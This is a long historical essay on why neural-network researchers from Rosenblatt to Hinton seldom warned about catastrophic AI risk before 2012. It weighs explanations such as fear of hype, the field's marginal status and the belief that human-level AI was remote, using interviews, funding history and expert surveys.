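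Frankenstein's monster is the best-known image of a creation that escapes its maker's control, so the newspapers had already raised that subject, if only as a joke. Rosenblatt could easily have responded in his preface that a machine for telling squares from circles threatened nobody, or that some distant successor might. Instead, he objected only that the headline made his research look disreputable. His complaint is good evidence that a leading connectionist associated talk of monsters with a loss of scientific credibility as early as 1961, but it does not show that he was hiding a worry of his own.

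### The dispute with Minsky

Marvin Minsky had been Rosenblatt's classmate at the Bronx High School of Science and had worked on neural networks before turning to symbolic AI. They argued at conferences in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and people in computing remembered the quarrels as entertaining to watch. Charles Rosen, who ran a neural network project at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), suspected that Minsky was upset to see an "upstart" winning fame in a field Minsky had abandoned for lack of success. Minsky himself said he had begun to worry about what a perceptron could not do.

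Some of the contempt was about publicity. Olazaran quotes Pamela McCorduck's 1979 history of AI, in which an unnamed scientist called Rosenblatt "a press agent's dream" and "a real medicine man". Leon Harmon, who had worked on one of the first computers, was still furious at finding a perceptron displayed beside it in the Smithsonian. Others liked Rosenblatt, and W. W. Bledsoe of the University of Texas thought he had charmed at least as many people as he irritated.

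In 1963 Seymour Papert, a South African mathematician, joined Minsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they set out to prove what perceptrons could not do. They were motivated partly by concern about how research money was being spent. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers were trying to get funds for bigger machines although the work didn't seem to be making progress. Papert wrote in 1988 that there had been "some hostility" behind the research and that he and Minsky had wanted to stop funds from being wasted on misleading applications. Proving their intuitions sometimes took years, so *Perceptrons* did not appear until 1969.

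Minsky and Papert's theorems covered perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable connections, which cannot learn exclusive-or directly from their inputs. For networks with more layers, they offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron would be sterile, and they acknowledged that someone might find a good way to train such networks. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that they had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure. Most AI researchers nevertheless took their book as a judgement against all neural networks.

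### Whether the book killed the field

By the 1980s connectionists had a simple story about these events. In a short 1988 history quoted by Olazaran, a writer named Cruz said that Rosenblatt made overblown claims, that Minsky and Papert exposed the limits of his machine, and that funding then moved almost entirely to symbolic AI. Cruz added that current researchers had to avoid such overselling "at all costs".

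Olazaran rejects this story on several grounds. Rosenblatt himself had published the limits of his machine. In 1962, for example, he wrote that the simplest perceptrons could not do "pure generalization". After learning to respond to a square on the left of the retina, they could not recognise one on the right that touched none of the same points. Minsky's objections had been familiar for years before the book came out. Neural network research was already in crisis by the mid-1960s, largely because nobody had found a satisfactory way to train networks with several adjustable layers. Widrow's group had turned to filters and antennas, and the SRI group moved into robotics after its money for neural networks ran out in 1966.

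Rosenblatt had also lost the competition for large grants by then. Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI research at ONR, said that well before the book Rosenblatt "was not successful in attracting more money, that I know for a fact". American science funding grew more slowly from about 1965, and agencies increasingly wanted practical results. The Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget required research to have direct military relevance. After Rosenblatt died, one of his Cornell colleagues said he had been a victim of the amendment.

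Olazaran objects to the popular story mainly because of its dates. A book published in 1969 could not have caused decisions that researchers and officials made in 1966. This objection does not depend on his view, as a sociologist, that scientific disputes end when one side gathers more allies and resources, and that neither side's technical superiority can explain the outcome. That view might lead him to play down the perceptron's technical failings. The book did discourage anyone who might have returned, and Olazaran calls it the final push. Minsky boasted in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before the book and that it "put a stop to those".

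### The boom of 1988

When neural networks became fashionable again, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, commissioned a national study of them. Widrow, who had built neural networks in the perceptron's day, directed the study. The Christian Science Monitor (1988) gave its cost as $700,000. Its panels heard some 250 presentations between October 1987 and February 1988. The physicist Richard Feynman asked the panels what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew this, and how well other techniques could do the same things.

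Widrow evidently remembered the earlier trouble. In his overview for MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), written in February 1988, he said that hype and extravagant claims cast "a dark shadow" over the field's solid achievements and made the work controversial among scientists. He thought the subject was partly to blame, because serious researchers were trying to model the brain and build computers out of brain-like parts, and an accurate description of that work often sounds sensational.

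Jasper Lupo, the DARPA manager who had commissioned the study, was less restrained. In his June 1988 foreword, he gave his personal view that neural networks would be the next major advance in computing. DARPA's plans became public the next month at a conference in San Diego. Lupo said there that the technology was "more important than the atom bomb", according to the trade newspaper *EE Times*, as quoted by Olazaran.

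Lupo seems to have been comparing the technology's importance with the atom bomb's, although the remark sounds like a statement about catastrophic risk because the bomb is the standard example of a technology that could destroy civilisation. He was promoting an eight-year programme that would cost $390 million. He also managed a weapons project on automatic target recognition, so military power was part of what he hoped the programme would provide. In the quotation, he doesn't mention people losing control of the technology. Lupo was also an official who funded connectionists, and the same comparison would be more relevant here if one of them had made it.

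DARPA eventually approved $33 million. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that this was for 17 months, after which the agency would decide whether to spend more; Olazaran gives 28 months. Fields, DARPA's deputy director of research, called the programme a gamble. He said that small networks did small things on small problems, but the theory was not good enough to show that large networks would do large things on large problems.

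People outside the agency promised a great deal. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, which reprints an article from 1989, reports that more than 100 companies were working on neural networks and describes the prospect of computer loan officers, bond traders and face-recognition systems. But the Christian Science Monitor reported that a network for assessing loans sometimes approved bad ones and that neural networks in general "are never guaranteed to give the correct answer". The president of the company behind the loan program replied that it made mistakes much less often than people did.

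### The argument from hype

The explanation can be set out as an argument:

1. To warn that a machine may cause a catastrophe is to claim that it, or something descended from it, will be very powerful.
2. Extravagant claims of power had cost neural network research money and respect.
3. Connectionists knew this and wanted to protect their field.
4. Connectionists who were worried therefore kept their worries to themselves.

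The first premise fits Good's warning about an ultraintelligent machine better than it fits Wiener's, which did not depend on machines becoming cleverer than people. A connectionist could have repeated Wiener's argument in 1965 or 1988 while insisting that current networks were weak, but readers might have missed the distinction. The Tulsa headline shows how easily a newspaper could combine a monster with a scientific breakthrough, and a researcher who had seen it would have had reason to avoid the whole subject.

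A more serious difficulty for this explanation is that connectionists also rarely denied that their networks were dangerous. A denial would not have exaggerated what the networks could do, so researchers anxious to seem modest should have been glad to say in public that their networks had no purposes of their own and could not threaten anyone, much as Samuel did when he answered Wiener. Perhaps they thought that even a denial would remind people of Frankenstein, or perhaps hardly anybody asked them about danger after the first headlines.

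The second premise is half right. Rosenblatt's publicity clearly lost him respect, but the evidence that it lost him funding is much weaker. His support declined as officials began to ask for practical results, and Denicoff told Olazaran that Rosenblatt never attracted really large sums "because he wasn't offering a large pay-off" in applications. By this account, Rosenblatt promised too little of what the agencies wanted. Funding agencies take advice, however, so other scientists' contempt may still have influenced officials without their saying so.

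A 1970 *Life* magazine article about symbolic AI was at least as extravagant as anything in the 1958 coverage of the perceptron, and it came much closer to describing loss of control. The article, by Brad Darrach, was about Shakey, a robot that SRI's former neural network group had built after switching to symbolic AI. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being, and that a few months after it reached genius level "its powers will be incalculable". Darrach added that the Defense Department might have to surrender the direction of military policy to machines. Minsky denied saying what Darrach attributed to him, and the SRI researchers heavily criticised the article.

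The article does not appear to have hurt them. Rosen thought that much of it was rubbish but that it was good in some ways, and he remembered with pleasure that "we got a lot of notoriety from it". Olazaran's impression is that it helped the group get funds. If he is right, the penalty for hype depended on whether researchers already had the agencies' support. Minsky's denial also shows that leading figures in symbolic AI, not only connectionists, disliked being associated with such predictions.

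The third premise depends less on whether hype really ruined the field than on whether connectionists believed it had. By 1988 some did, including Cruz, and Widrow worried about the damage hype was doing at that time. The belief is much harder to find in earlier years. In the summer of 1958 there was no perceptron scandal to learn from, and Rosenblatt was making bold claims freely. Yet in his *Research Trends* article he looked forward to a machine free of human control without expressing any caution. Wariness learned from the perceptron publicity can't explain why he was already silent about risk when that publicity began.

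### Whether anyone gave this reason

The best evidence for the conclusion would be a statement from before 2012 in which a connectionist says he avoided talking about danger because it would sound like hype. Rosenblatt's preface, Widrow's overview and Cruz's history come closest, but none contains such a statement. Rosenblatt complained about other people's exaggeration. Widrow and Cruz wanted researchers to stop exaggerating because they worried about the field's reputation, and Cruz used the phrase "a danger to be avoided" to refer to overselling.

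Researchers who avoided discussing catastrophic risk to protect their reputations would be unlikely to say so in print, so the lack of such statements is only weak evidence against wariness of hype as an explanation. But without them, the explanation rests on inference, which has to account for everything the same researchers were willing to say.

Connectionists were still willing to make large promises. Rosenblatt remained ambitious after his complaint, and in his last years he was working on a perceptron that would see, hear and speak, which he called Tobermory after a talking cat in a Saki story. In 1988 Widrow deplored extravagant claims, but according to *EE Times* he had also wanted DARPA's study to request nearly $2 billion, five times the $390 million it proposed. He would not have wanted that much money for a technology he expected to be unimportant. Fear of hype should have discouraged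 these promises as well as warnings, since both implied that the technology would be powerful. It therefore cannot by itself explain why connectionists talked so much more about benefits than about dangers.

### Benefits attract funds and dangers do not

A defender of the explanation can reply that researchers risk ridicule with both promises and warnings, but only promises bring in money. A researcher might accept that risk to get a grant but see no reason to accept it to give a warning.

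This example uses invented numbers to show what must be true for the reply to work. Suppose that any extravagant claim lowers a researcher's reputation by 3 points. He still makes promises, because each brings in funding worth 10 points, but he doesn't give a warning, because the satisfaction of having spoken out is worth only 1 point to him. If the perceptron affair had never happened and the claim lowered his reputation by only half a point, he would give the warning, so in this example the memory of hype does explain his silence.

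Now suppose that a warning also frightens the people who fund the researcher's work, and that he loses 4 points as a result. He will keep quiet even if nobody has heard of the perceptron and extravagant claims carry no penalty. Self-interest then explains his silence, and the memory of 1958 makes no difference. Both cases fit the record of promises without warnings, so that record cannot show which is closer to the truth.

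It is also less obvious than the reply assumes how funders would have reacted to a warning. Fear could be very effective at raising money. The United States created ARPA in reaction to the Soviet Sputnik satellite, and Lupo mentioned in his foreword to the MIT Lincoln Laboratory report that Europe and Japan were promoting their own neural network programmes. But in those cases the threat was that somebody else would have the better machine. An agency that hoped to use neural networks to find targets would have been much less receptive to a warning that it might lose control of its own machines. Since hardly any connectionist gave such a warning, nobody knows how ONR or DARPA would have responded.

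Wariness of hype might also have made researchers less worried about disaster, rather than just less willing to voice their worries. A researcher who has spent years hearing that thinking machines are imminent learns to discount such claims, and he will probably discount predictions of disaster for the same reason. Leo Pape, who told Kruel that people overestimated the risks of AI partly because scientists oversold it, fits this description.

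## The marginal status of neural networks

For much of the period from 1970 to 2011, neural network researchers had few colleagues and often had trouble finding jobs or getting papers accepted. Their marginal status is a common explanation for why they rarely discussed catastrophic risk, but it combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. One is that people struggling to make a method work don't worry that it will work too well. Another is that nobody would have listened to them. The third is that such a small field could not spare anyone to think about the distant future. Neural networks were also not marginal for the whole period.

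### Hinton in Edinburgh

Hinton started his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, was an eminent chemist who had switched to neural networks at about 40 and had worked with David Willshaw on networks that store memories. Longuet-Higgins gave up on neural networks around the time Hinton arrived. He was impressed by the doctoral thesis of Terry Winograd, whose program used symbols and rules to obey typed English commands to move simulated blocks.

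Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that he and Longuet-Higgins argued at almost every meeting, often shouting, until he had nearly finished his thesis. Longuet-Higgins would listen, understand the work and say it was the wrong approach. Hinton kept promising to switch to symbolic AI if his networks didn't work within six months, and then needed another six months. He thinks he survived as a student only because his father, like Longuet-Higgins, was a fellow of the Royal Society, which would have made it embarrassing to get rid of him.

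Other students told Hinton that Minsky and Papert had proved neural networks were nonsense. They also objected that networks couldn't do recursion, in which a procedure calls itself to do part of its own job. For example, a program can draw a capital I by drawing a capital T and adding a stroke at the bottom. It has to store its place in the I while it draws the T, then resume. Hinton built a network that did this with the same neurons for both letters. Temporary changes in its connections linked the states of its groups of neurons to one another and to a counter showing the level of the task. When the network finished the T, it turned the counter back by one, which restored the states linked to that level and let it continue the I.

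He described this network in 1973 in his first talk to the research group. "There was no audience for it," he recalled. His listeners wondered why anyone would want a neural network to do something an ordinary computer did easily.

Hinton told these stories half a century later, after neural networks had prevailed, and he may have made them more dramatic. The details vary a little. He told Edinburgh that Harry Barrow got the only AI faculty job then available in Britain, but he told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, on *Machine Learning*, a podcast series about the history of the field, that Alan Bundy got it.

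### Jobs and numbers before the boom

The shortage of jobs also affected researchers in symbolic AI, and was not a punishment for working on neural networks. Hinton blames the shortage on a scathing report about AI that the mathematician James Lighthill wrote for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. But Lighthill criticized research on the brain less harshly than the rest of AI, and Hinton's friend Mark Steedman, who worked on symbolic AI, had to take a job in psychology.

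Hinton left research for a few months to teach, unpaid, at a London school for troubled children. He then worked at Sussex and at the University of California, San Diego, where Rumelhart thought neural networks were worth considering. Hinton later moved to Carnegie Mellon. Allen Newell, a founder of symbolic AI who taught there, didn't believe in neural networks, but he wasn't certain they were nonsense, so he thought the university should have one person working on them.

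In the United States, symbolic AI had most of the money. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of symbolic AI and neural networks, reports that a small circle at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75 per cent of the AI research funding that ARPA and the Air Force granted between 1964 and 1974.

The best count of connectionists comes from Rappa and Debackere (1991), in *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*. They thought perhaps no more than a few hundred people worldwide worked on neural networks in the early 1970s. From books, journals and conference proceedings, they identified more than 3,000 for 1988 and 1989, of whom 720 returned a questionnaire sent out in 1990. They classed a quarter of the respondents as pioneers, meaning they had entered the field before it became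 respectable.

Nearly 70 per cent of the pioneers had started as students, compared with about 40 per cent of the later arrivals. The pioneers also reported being influenced more by intellectual interest and less by funding, the chance of recognition and the opinions of leading researchers. If that is accurate, the people who stayed in the field during the 1970s cared unusually little what their colleagues thought of them, which makes it less likely that fear of scorn kept them quiet about danger. But the survey only reached people who were still publishing in the late 1980s, so it missed anyone who had left because of that scorn.

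### The lean years after 1995

In the 1990s a rival method, the support vector machine, drew researchers away from neural networks. Its supporters objected that neural networks "aren't convex". Training either kind of system means adjusting numbers to reduce an error, like walking downhill in fog. With a support vector machine, the ground is a single bowl, so walking downhill eventually leads to the lowest point, but there is no such guarantee with a neural network.

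A very small network shows why. Suppose it has one input, one hidden unit and one output, without thresholds, and should pass on its input unchanged. It multiplies the input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*, so for an input of 1 the squared error is

(*ab* − 1)²

The error is 0 when both weights are 1 or both are −1. Halfway between these solutions, where both weights are 0, the error is 1. The error surface is therefore not shaped like a bowl, where no point between two lowest points can be higher than they are. Training that started with both weights at 0 would get stuck, because a small change to either weight alone doesn't change the output.

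Many researchers concluded that large networks would get trapped in poor solutions. Hinton complains that they hardly ever checked whether this happened. Networks with many weights often found good enough solutions, though nobody could guarantee this in advance.

An anonymous French computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues in 2018 that only five laboratories in the world had known how to train neural networks, and that until 2010 "you couldn't publish a paper" on them. When LeCun was a guest professor at this researcher's laboratory, people had to make an effort to eat with him. In 2007 the organisers of NIPS (now NeurIPS) turned down the neural network researchers, who then held their own meeting at a Vancouver hotel and drove participants there. LeCun gave a talk called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?" at the meeting.

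According to Cardon and colleagues, Rumelhart, McClelland and their co-workers chose the term "parallel distributed processing" in the 1980s because "connectionism" had a bad reputation. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, a 2003 paper by the Microsoft researchers Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, still called neural networks a powerful technology for reading documents. But it also mentioned that the organisers of NIPS had noticed in 2000 that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. This may have been prejudice, or the papers may have been worse.

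Some of the recollections are exaggerated. Twelve of the influential conference papers from 2008 to 2010 that Birhane and colleagues graded were about neural networks, so researchers could publish such papers before the end of 2010. Hinton told Mitchell that nobody at MIT, Stanford or Berkeley believed in neural networks, but Rumelhart worked at Stanford from 1987 until 1998, and Ng's group there was publishing on neural networks by 2008. Hinton may have been thinking of computer science departments in the years between.

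### A large literature and a small group

Publication counts give a different impression of these years. Cardon and colleagues searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for terms typical of each school, such as "perceptron" and "backprop" for connectionism and "expert system" and "theorem prover" for symbolic AI. They compared how many of each school's publications other researchers cited in each period up to 2005. Symbolic AI led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s. Connectionism was clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s, as its leading researchers were entering what the French researcher called a "colossal winter".

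Connectionists could overtake symbolic AI while losing to support vector machines, which the comparison leaves out. Symbolic AI was declining. Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999, according to Communications of the ACM. The search for "artificial neural network" would also find papers by engineers who used networks to control machines and by physicists who used them to sort data. Few of these engineers and physicists belonged to the group around Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, who wanted to train deep networks and were unpopular within machine learning.

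The totals are even less useful for judging which approach was marginal before 2012. The searches found 106,278 connectionist publications and 65,522 symbolic ones, but Cardon and colleagues ran them in 2018 and included "deep learning" as a search term, so the connectionist total includes several years of publications from the later boom.

Marginality could explain silence about catastrophic risk only among the researchers who wanted to build intelligence with deep networks, a group that was small and isolated in 2000. The thousands of people who used neural networks as tools were not isolated, and most of them had no more reason to discuss runaway machines than other engineers did.

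### The Canadian programme

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, directed by Hinton. LeCun and Bengio were members, along with researchers who studied the brain. CIFAR pays for researchers from different universities to meet and work together, rather than running its own laboratories. This is valuable when each researcher has few sympathetic colleagues at their own university.

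Cardon and colleagues describe CIFAR as the group's exclusive source of support between 1995 and 2007, but CIFAR's programme didn't exist for the first nine of those years. LeCun worked in AT&T's research laboratories for much of that time. From 1998 to 2001 Hinton ran the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London, which a charitable foundation paid for. His methods were out of fashion, but the Royal Society elected him a fellow in 1998, and he was eminent enough that he could have published his opinions about the future of AI in a newspaper.

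### Trying to make networks work

One explanation is that researchers struggling to get a network to learn anything at all won't worry that its successors will be too capable. Hinton gave a version of this explanation in a 2025 interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025). Asked how he could have failed to foresee the danger, he said that neural networks had been very primitive 20 or 30 years earlier, and that worrying about them becoming smarter than people would have seemed silly. He also said that others had recognised the danger 20 years before and that he had been slow to do so.

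Working on an unproven method doesn't always stop researchers from worrying about its dangers. The physicist Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, when nobody knew how to produce one, and had the British Admiralty keep the patent secret because he feared what the reaction could do. Szilard expected his idea to work, but the connectionists who stayed in their field expected theirs to work too. Hinton probably would not have kept asking for another six months if he had thought his networks were hopeless. The argument that marginal status discouraged thinking about risk is more plausible if it is about attention, since a researcher who is confident of eventual success can still think mostly about current failures.

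In the late 1980s, connectionists had much less reason to feel they were failing. Hinton told Mitchell that after the backpropagation results of 1986 "we thought, we can solve everything." One of those results came from a network that learned about two family trees. Each fact was a triple made up of a person, a relationship and a relative, and the network had to predict the relative from the other two. Hinton trained it on 104 triples and kept eight for testing. The network learned to use nationality and generation, though nobody had programmed it to represent either.

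None of the leading connectionists is known to have mentioned danger during the optimism of 1986, which suggests that the field's struggles were not the only reason researchers didn't think about it. But that optimism may have been narrower than it sounds. Hinton meant that a network with enough examples would find its own way of representing a problem and dividing the work among its units. A researcher could believe this without expecting a machine to have plans of its own.

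The success of 2012 is a harder test, because by then networks were beating the best rival systems, not just learning family trees. In December 2012 Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid for a company Hinton had set up with Krizhevsky and Sutskever, and the price reached $44 million. Yet Hinton told Mitchell that he only realised early in 2023 how serious the threat to humanity was. The delay of more than ten years suggests that the networks' success was not enough to worry their inventors. They also had to believe that systems which recognised photographs might lead fairly soon to machines more intelligent than people.

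Schmidhuber and Pape fit this version of the argument. They were colleagues at the same small institute and about equally marginal, but only Schmidhuber thought success was near, and only he wrote about machines replacing people. Their expectations explain why only one of them wrote about this better than their circumstances do.

### Finding an audience

A warning about neural networks would have sounded especially strange to people who thought that neural networks didn't work. If Hinton had told the Edinburgh group in 1973 that neural networks might one day escape human control, his listeners would presumably have replied that the networks couldn't even do recursion. Such skepticism could explain why researchers kept any worries to themselves, or why any warnings they gave went unheard.

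This argument also doesn't fit the late 1980s well. By then NETtalk had been on television, and connectionists had their own journals and professional society. Even in the lean years, they could talk to one another without convincing their opponents. *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* quotes a press profile that describes how LeCun, starting out in a field that other scientists considered taboo, looked for intellectual "soulmates" such as Hinton. Connectionists could have discussed danger in their own workshops without anyone calling the whole approach nonsense. Such discussions might have left no record, but a lack of outside listeners wouldn't have prevented them.

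Neural network researchers could sometimes reach a large audience despite scepticism about their method. Hinton says he told about a thousand people at NIPS in 2009 to buy Nvidia's graphics processors for machine learning, because these would make their programs run about 30 times as fast. Schmidhuber had a much smaller following when he replied to Kruel, but that didn't stop him from replying. Even readers interested in the subject discounted what he said, which supports the idea that a warning could go unheard.

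The lack of an audience can't explain Hinton's reticence after 2012. Brooke Gladstone interviewed him for radio in January 2023, while he was still at Google, and On the Media broadcast the interview after he had left, in *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. When she asked whether any uses of AI concerned him, he named autonomous weapons. When she asked for something subtler, he said he was hesitant to predict more than five years ahead. She even raised the singularity, the idea that a breakthrough in AI could transform what it means to be human, and he said that some kind of symbiosis was quite likely.

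In the same interview, he explained that 10,000 copies of a network on 10,000 computers can share everything they learn, whereas people have to pass on their knowledge slowly through language. He later gave this as the reason he had come to see AI as a threat to humanity. He didn't draw that conclusion on air in January, even though he was asked a direct question in front of a national audience. He may not have reached it yet, or he may have been reluctant to say it while Google employed him.

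### Nobody to spare

The third argument is that in a field of a few hundred people, everyone may be needed to keep the research going, and a student worried about finding a job is unlikely to write a book about the next century. Wiener and Weizenbaum were established professors when they published their warnings, but neural network research in the 1970s had few established professors and depended heavily on students.

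The size of the field alone could greatly affect whether anyone discussed catastrophic risk. Suppose that one researcher in 1,000, an invented rate, takes up the long-term dangers of their work. In a field of 300 people, the chance that nobody does is 0.999 to the 300th power, or about 74 per cent. In a field of 3,000, it is only about 5 per cent. At that rate, and with Rappa and Debackere's counts of researchers, silence would be unsurprising in the early 1970s but would need an explanation by 1989.

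The calculation assumes that newcomers to a growing field are as likely to ask such questions as the people already in it. But in the survey, the later arrivals cared more than the pioneers about funding, recognition and other researchers' successes, so a field that grew tenfold may not have gained ten times as many people interested in the distant future. Warnings also take time to write, and Warwick's book came out in 1997, several years after the boom.

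Researchers in a small field can still work on large questions if the field attracts people who like them. At Schmidhuber's institute, Hutter worked on his theory of ideal agents and Legg on his thesis about superintelligent machines. The CIFAR programme was also small, but it focused on perception, so it brought computer scientists together with neuroscientists rather than with people who studied the social effects of technology.

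People who studied the long-term risks of AI had their own organisations in the 2000s. The Singularity Institute began in Atlanta in 2000 and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, but neither grew out of neural network research. In January 2015 another outside organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and Hinton, LeCun and Bengio signed it. The letter was mild, and signing it took far less effort than writing a warning, but their signatures suggest that leading connectionists were willing to support work on the subject once somebody else had organised it. Their field had money and thousands of members in the late 1980s, but nobody is known to have asked them to sign anything similar then.

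## The belief that human-level AI was remote

Hinton said it would once have seemed silly to worry about neural networks becoming smarter than people. The argument behind this remark is that human-level AI is many decades away and dangers that far off need no attention now. A researcher could have accepted this argument at almost any time between 1958 and 2012, whether or not the field was well funded. Unlike wariness of hype, it also explains why connectionists rarely denied that their machines were dangerous. Researchers who thought the question was premature had little reason to publish either a warning or a denial.

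The argument holds only if the danger begins when machines are about as capable as people. Wiener's warning also applied to less capable machines, so anyone who agreed with him had to worry about machines that were much nearer. But when Hinton explains why he was slow to see the danger, he talks about machines becoming smarter than people, which was Good's worry and not Wiener's.

### Remote, impossible or not my subject

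The belief that human-level AI was remote can explain a lack of concern only among researchers who expected it to arrive eventually. Imagine three connectionists in 1990. Anna expects human-level AI in about a century, Boris thinks no machine will ever reach it, and Clare, who trains networks to find faults in jet engines, has no opinion because her work doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose all three learn, from a source they trust completely, that human-level AI will arrive in ten years. Anna has a reason to start worrying. Boris has to give up his whole view of the mind before he can worry. Clare may find the news interesting and carry on with her work.

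A poll from 2006 suggests that researchers like Boris were common. It was taken at AI@50, a conference held at Dartmouth College 50 years after the summer meeting there that launched AI as a field. The audience consisted of prominent researchers, graduate students and a few theoreticians. The organisers did not publish the results, but Vincent Müller, who had taken part, later obtained them, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) includes a selection. One question asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 23 chose a date within 50 years, 50 chose more than 50 years and 50 chose "never".

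The wording probably led more people to choose "never". It echoed the founders' conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, so someone who expected machines to do physics but doubted they would ever have a sense of humour could choose "never". On the same day, the audience estimated when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to make a machine simulation of human thought. This time only 15 of 110 chose "never", and 51 chose a date within 50 years. People's answers about how remote human-level AI was evidently depended a good deal on the question. The votes also don't show what connectionists thought, and AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* warns that polls of this kind seem to include many people who don't work in AI.

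Researchers who had no opinion about when human-level AI would arrive are harder to count, because they could choose not to answer surveys on the question. Müller and Bostrom write that general AI had become only a long-term guiding idea for most of the field, which concentrated on specific scientific and engineering problems. If so, many researchers probably never had a date in mind.

### Hinton's dates

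The clearest evidence of when Hinton expected human-level AI comes from long after 2012. When he left Google in 2023, he told *The New York Times* that a few people had believed machines could become smarter than people, but that most, including him, had thought it was "way off". The Decoder quotes his old estimate as "30 to 50 years or even longer away". That March he had told CBS that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less (Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*). When the CBS interviewer mentioned that some people expected it in five, Hinton would not completely rule that out, although a few years earlier he would have said "no way" (transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*).

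The two ranges differ by ten years at the near end, which is a small discrepancy for someone recalling a vague expectation. Hinton also didn't say when he held that expectation, which is a bigger problem. "Until quite recently" suggests the years just before 2023. In 1990 he may have thought human-level AI was much further off, or he may not have thought about a date at all.

Hinton's 2018 interview with the writer Martin Ford is better evidence in one respect, because he gave it before he changed his mind. Ford asked him when a machine might hold a wide-ranging two-hour conversation as well as a person. Hinton saw a reasonable probability that this would happen in 10 to 100 years, and a very small probability that it would happen before the end of the next decade (Ford, *Architects of Intelligence*, 2018).

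Hinton then gave a different reason for not worrying. He thought there was a big probability that something else would wipe out humanity within the century. He named two threats "much bigger than AI", nuclear war and a lethal virus made by a disgruntled graduate student, and said people should worry about those rather than ultra-intelligent systems. At least in 2018, then, his reasons did not all depend on human-level AI being remote, since nuclear war might still be the more urgent danger even if such AI were due in 15 years.

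In his account from June 2025, in the transcript published by The Singju Post, he says he recognised only a few years earlier that machines getting smarter than people was "a real risk that might be coming quite soon". This could mean that he had always thought the risk real but distant, or that he had previously disbelieved it or never considered it. His usual explanation for changing his mind is that copies of a digital network can pool what they learn. That is a reason to think that machines will surpass people, not just a reason to expect it sooner, so it seems likely that he changed his mind about more than the date.

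### Forecasts made at the time

In the 1980s, people who thought human-level AI was remote could point to earlier predictions that had failed. According to Open Philanthropy (2016), the roboticist Hans Moravec claimed that John McCarthy, a founder of symbolic AI, had started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, which seemed plausible at the time. Good's guess of about 20 years had also failed. But the boldest forecasts were not typical. The median answer in the 1972 poll that Michie reported was 50 years, which Grace converts to 2022.

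Better forecasts exist for the end of the period. In March 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers who wanted to build artificial general intelligence. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported that most of them expected human-level AI within the coming decades, and that all of them saw some chance of reaching some of the survey's milestones in that time. The milestones included passing the Turing test (in which a machine has to be taken for a person in conversation), doing a third-grader's schoolwork, and doing science worthy of a Nobel prize. The experts disagreed about the order in which these would be reached. One thought the Nobel science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test would have to hide its mental superiority.

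Two later polls asked similar questions. For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom asked people at a conference when human-level machine intelligence might be developed, and 35 replied. In May 2013 Müller and Bostrom asked 100 of the most cited living authors in AI when a machine might be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and 29 replied. The table gives the median years by which respondents saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of success. The AGI-09 figures are for passing the Turing test and come from AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*.

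| Respondents | 10 per cent | 50 per cent | 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 at AGI-09 (2009) | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| 35 in Sandberg and Bostrom's survey (2011) | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| 29 of the most cited AI authors (2013) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

AI Impacts points out that the people at AGI-09 were probably unusually optimistic, since they had chosen to attend a conference about building human-level AI. The most cited authors were not selected for optimism, yet their median date was only ten years later. They answered a few months after the ImageNet result, which may have influenced some of them.

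Hinton's "way off" was similar to other forecasts of the time. If he thought in 2010 that human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away, he expected it between 2040 and 2060. The people at AGI-09 gave it an even chance by 2040, and the median date among Kruel's respondents was 2035. Some of the people who gave such dates discussed the danger at length, while Hinton did not. Expectations about timing can't explain that difference, because they were nearly the same.

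Expecting human-level AI soon didn't necessarily make people afraid of it. In a poll taken after the AGI-11 conference, nearly half of the 60 respondents expected AGI before 2030, and about 85 per cent thought it would benefit humankind, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*. Opinions had been more divided at AGI-09, an earlier conference in the series. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), a magazine article by Goertzel and his colleagues, describes their survey of 21 people there. It asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first machine to pass the Turing test came from an open source project, the US military or a for-profit company. Four respondents put the chance above 60 per cent in all three cases. Several worried mainly about the machine, and others about the people who would control it.

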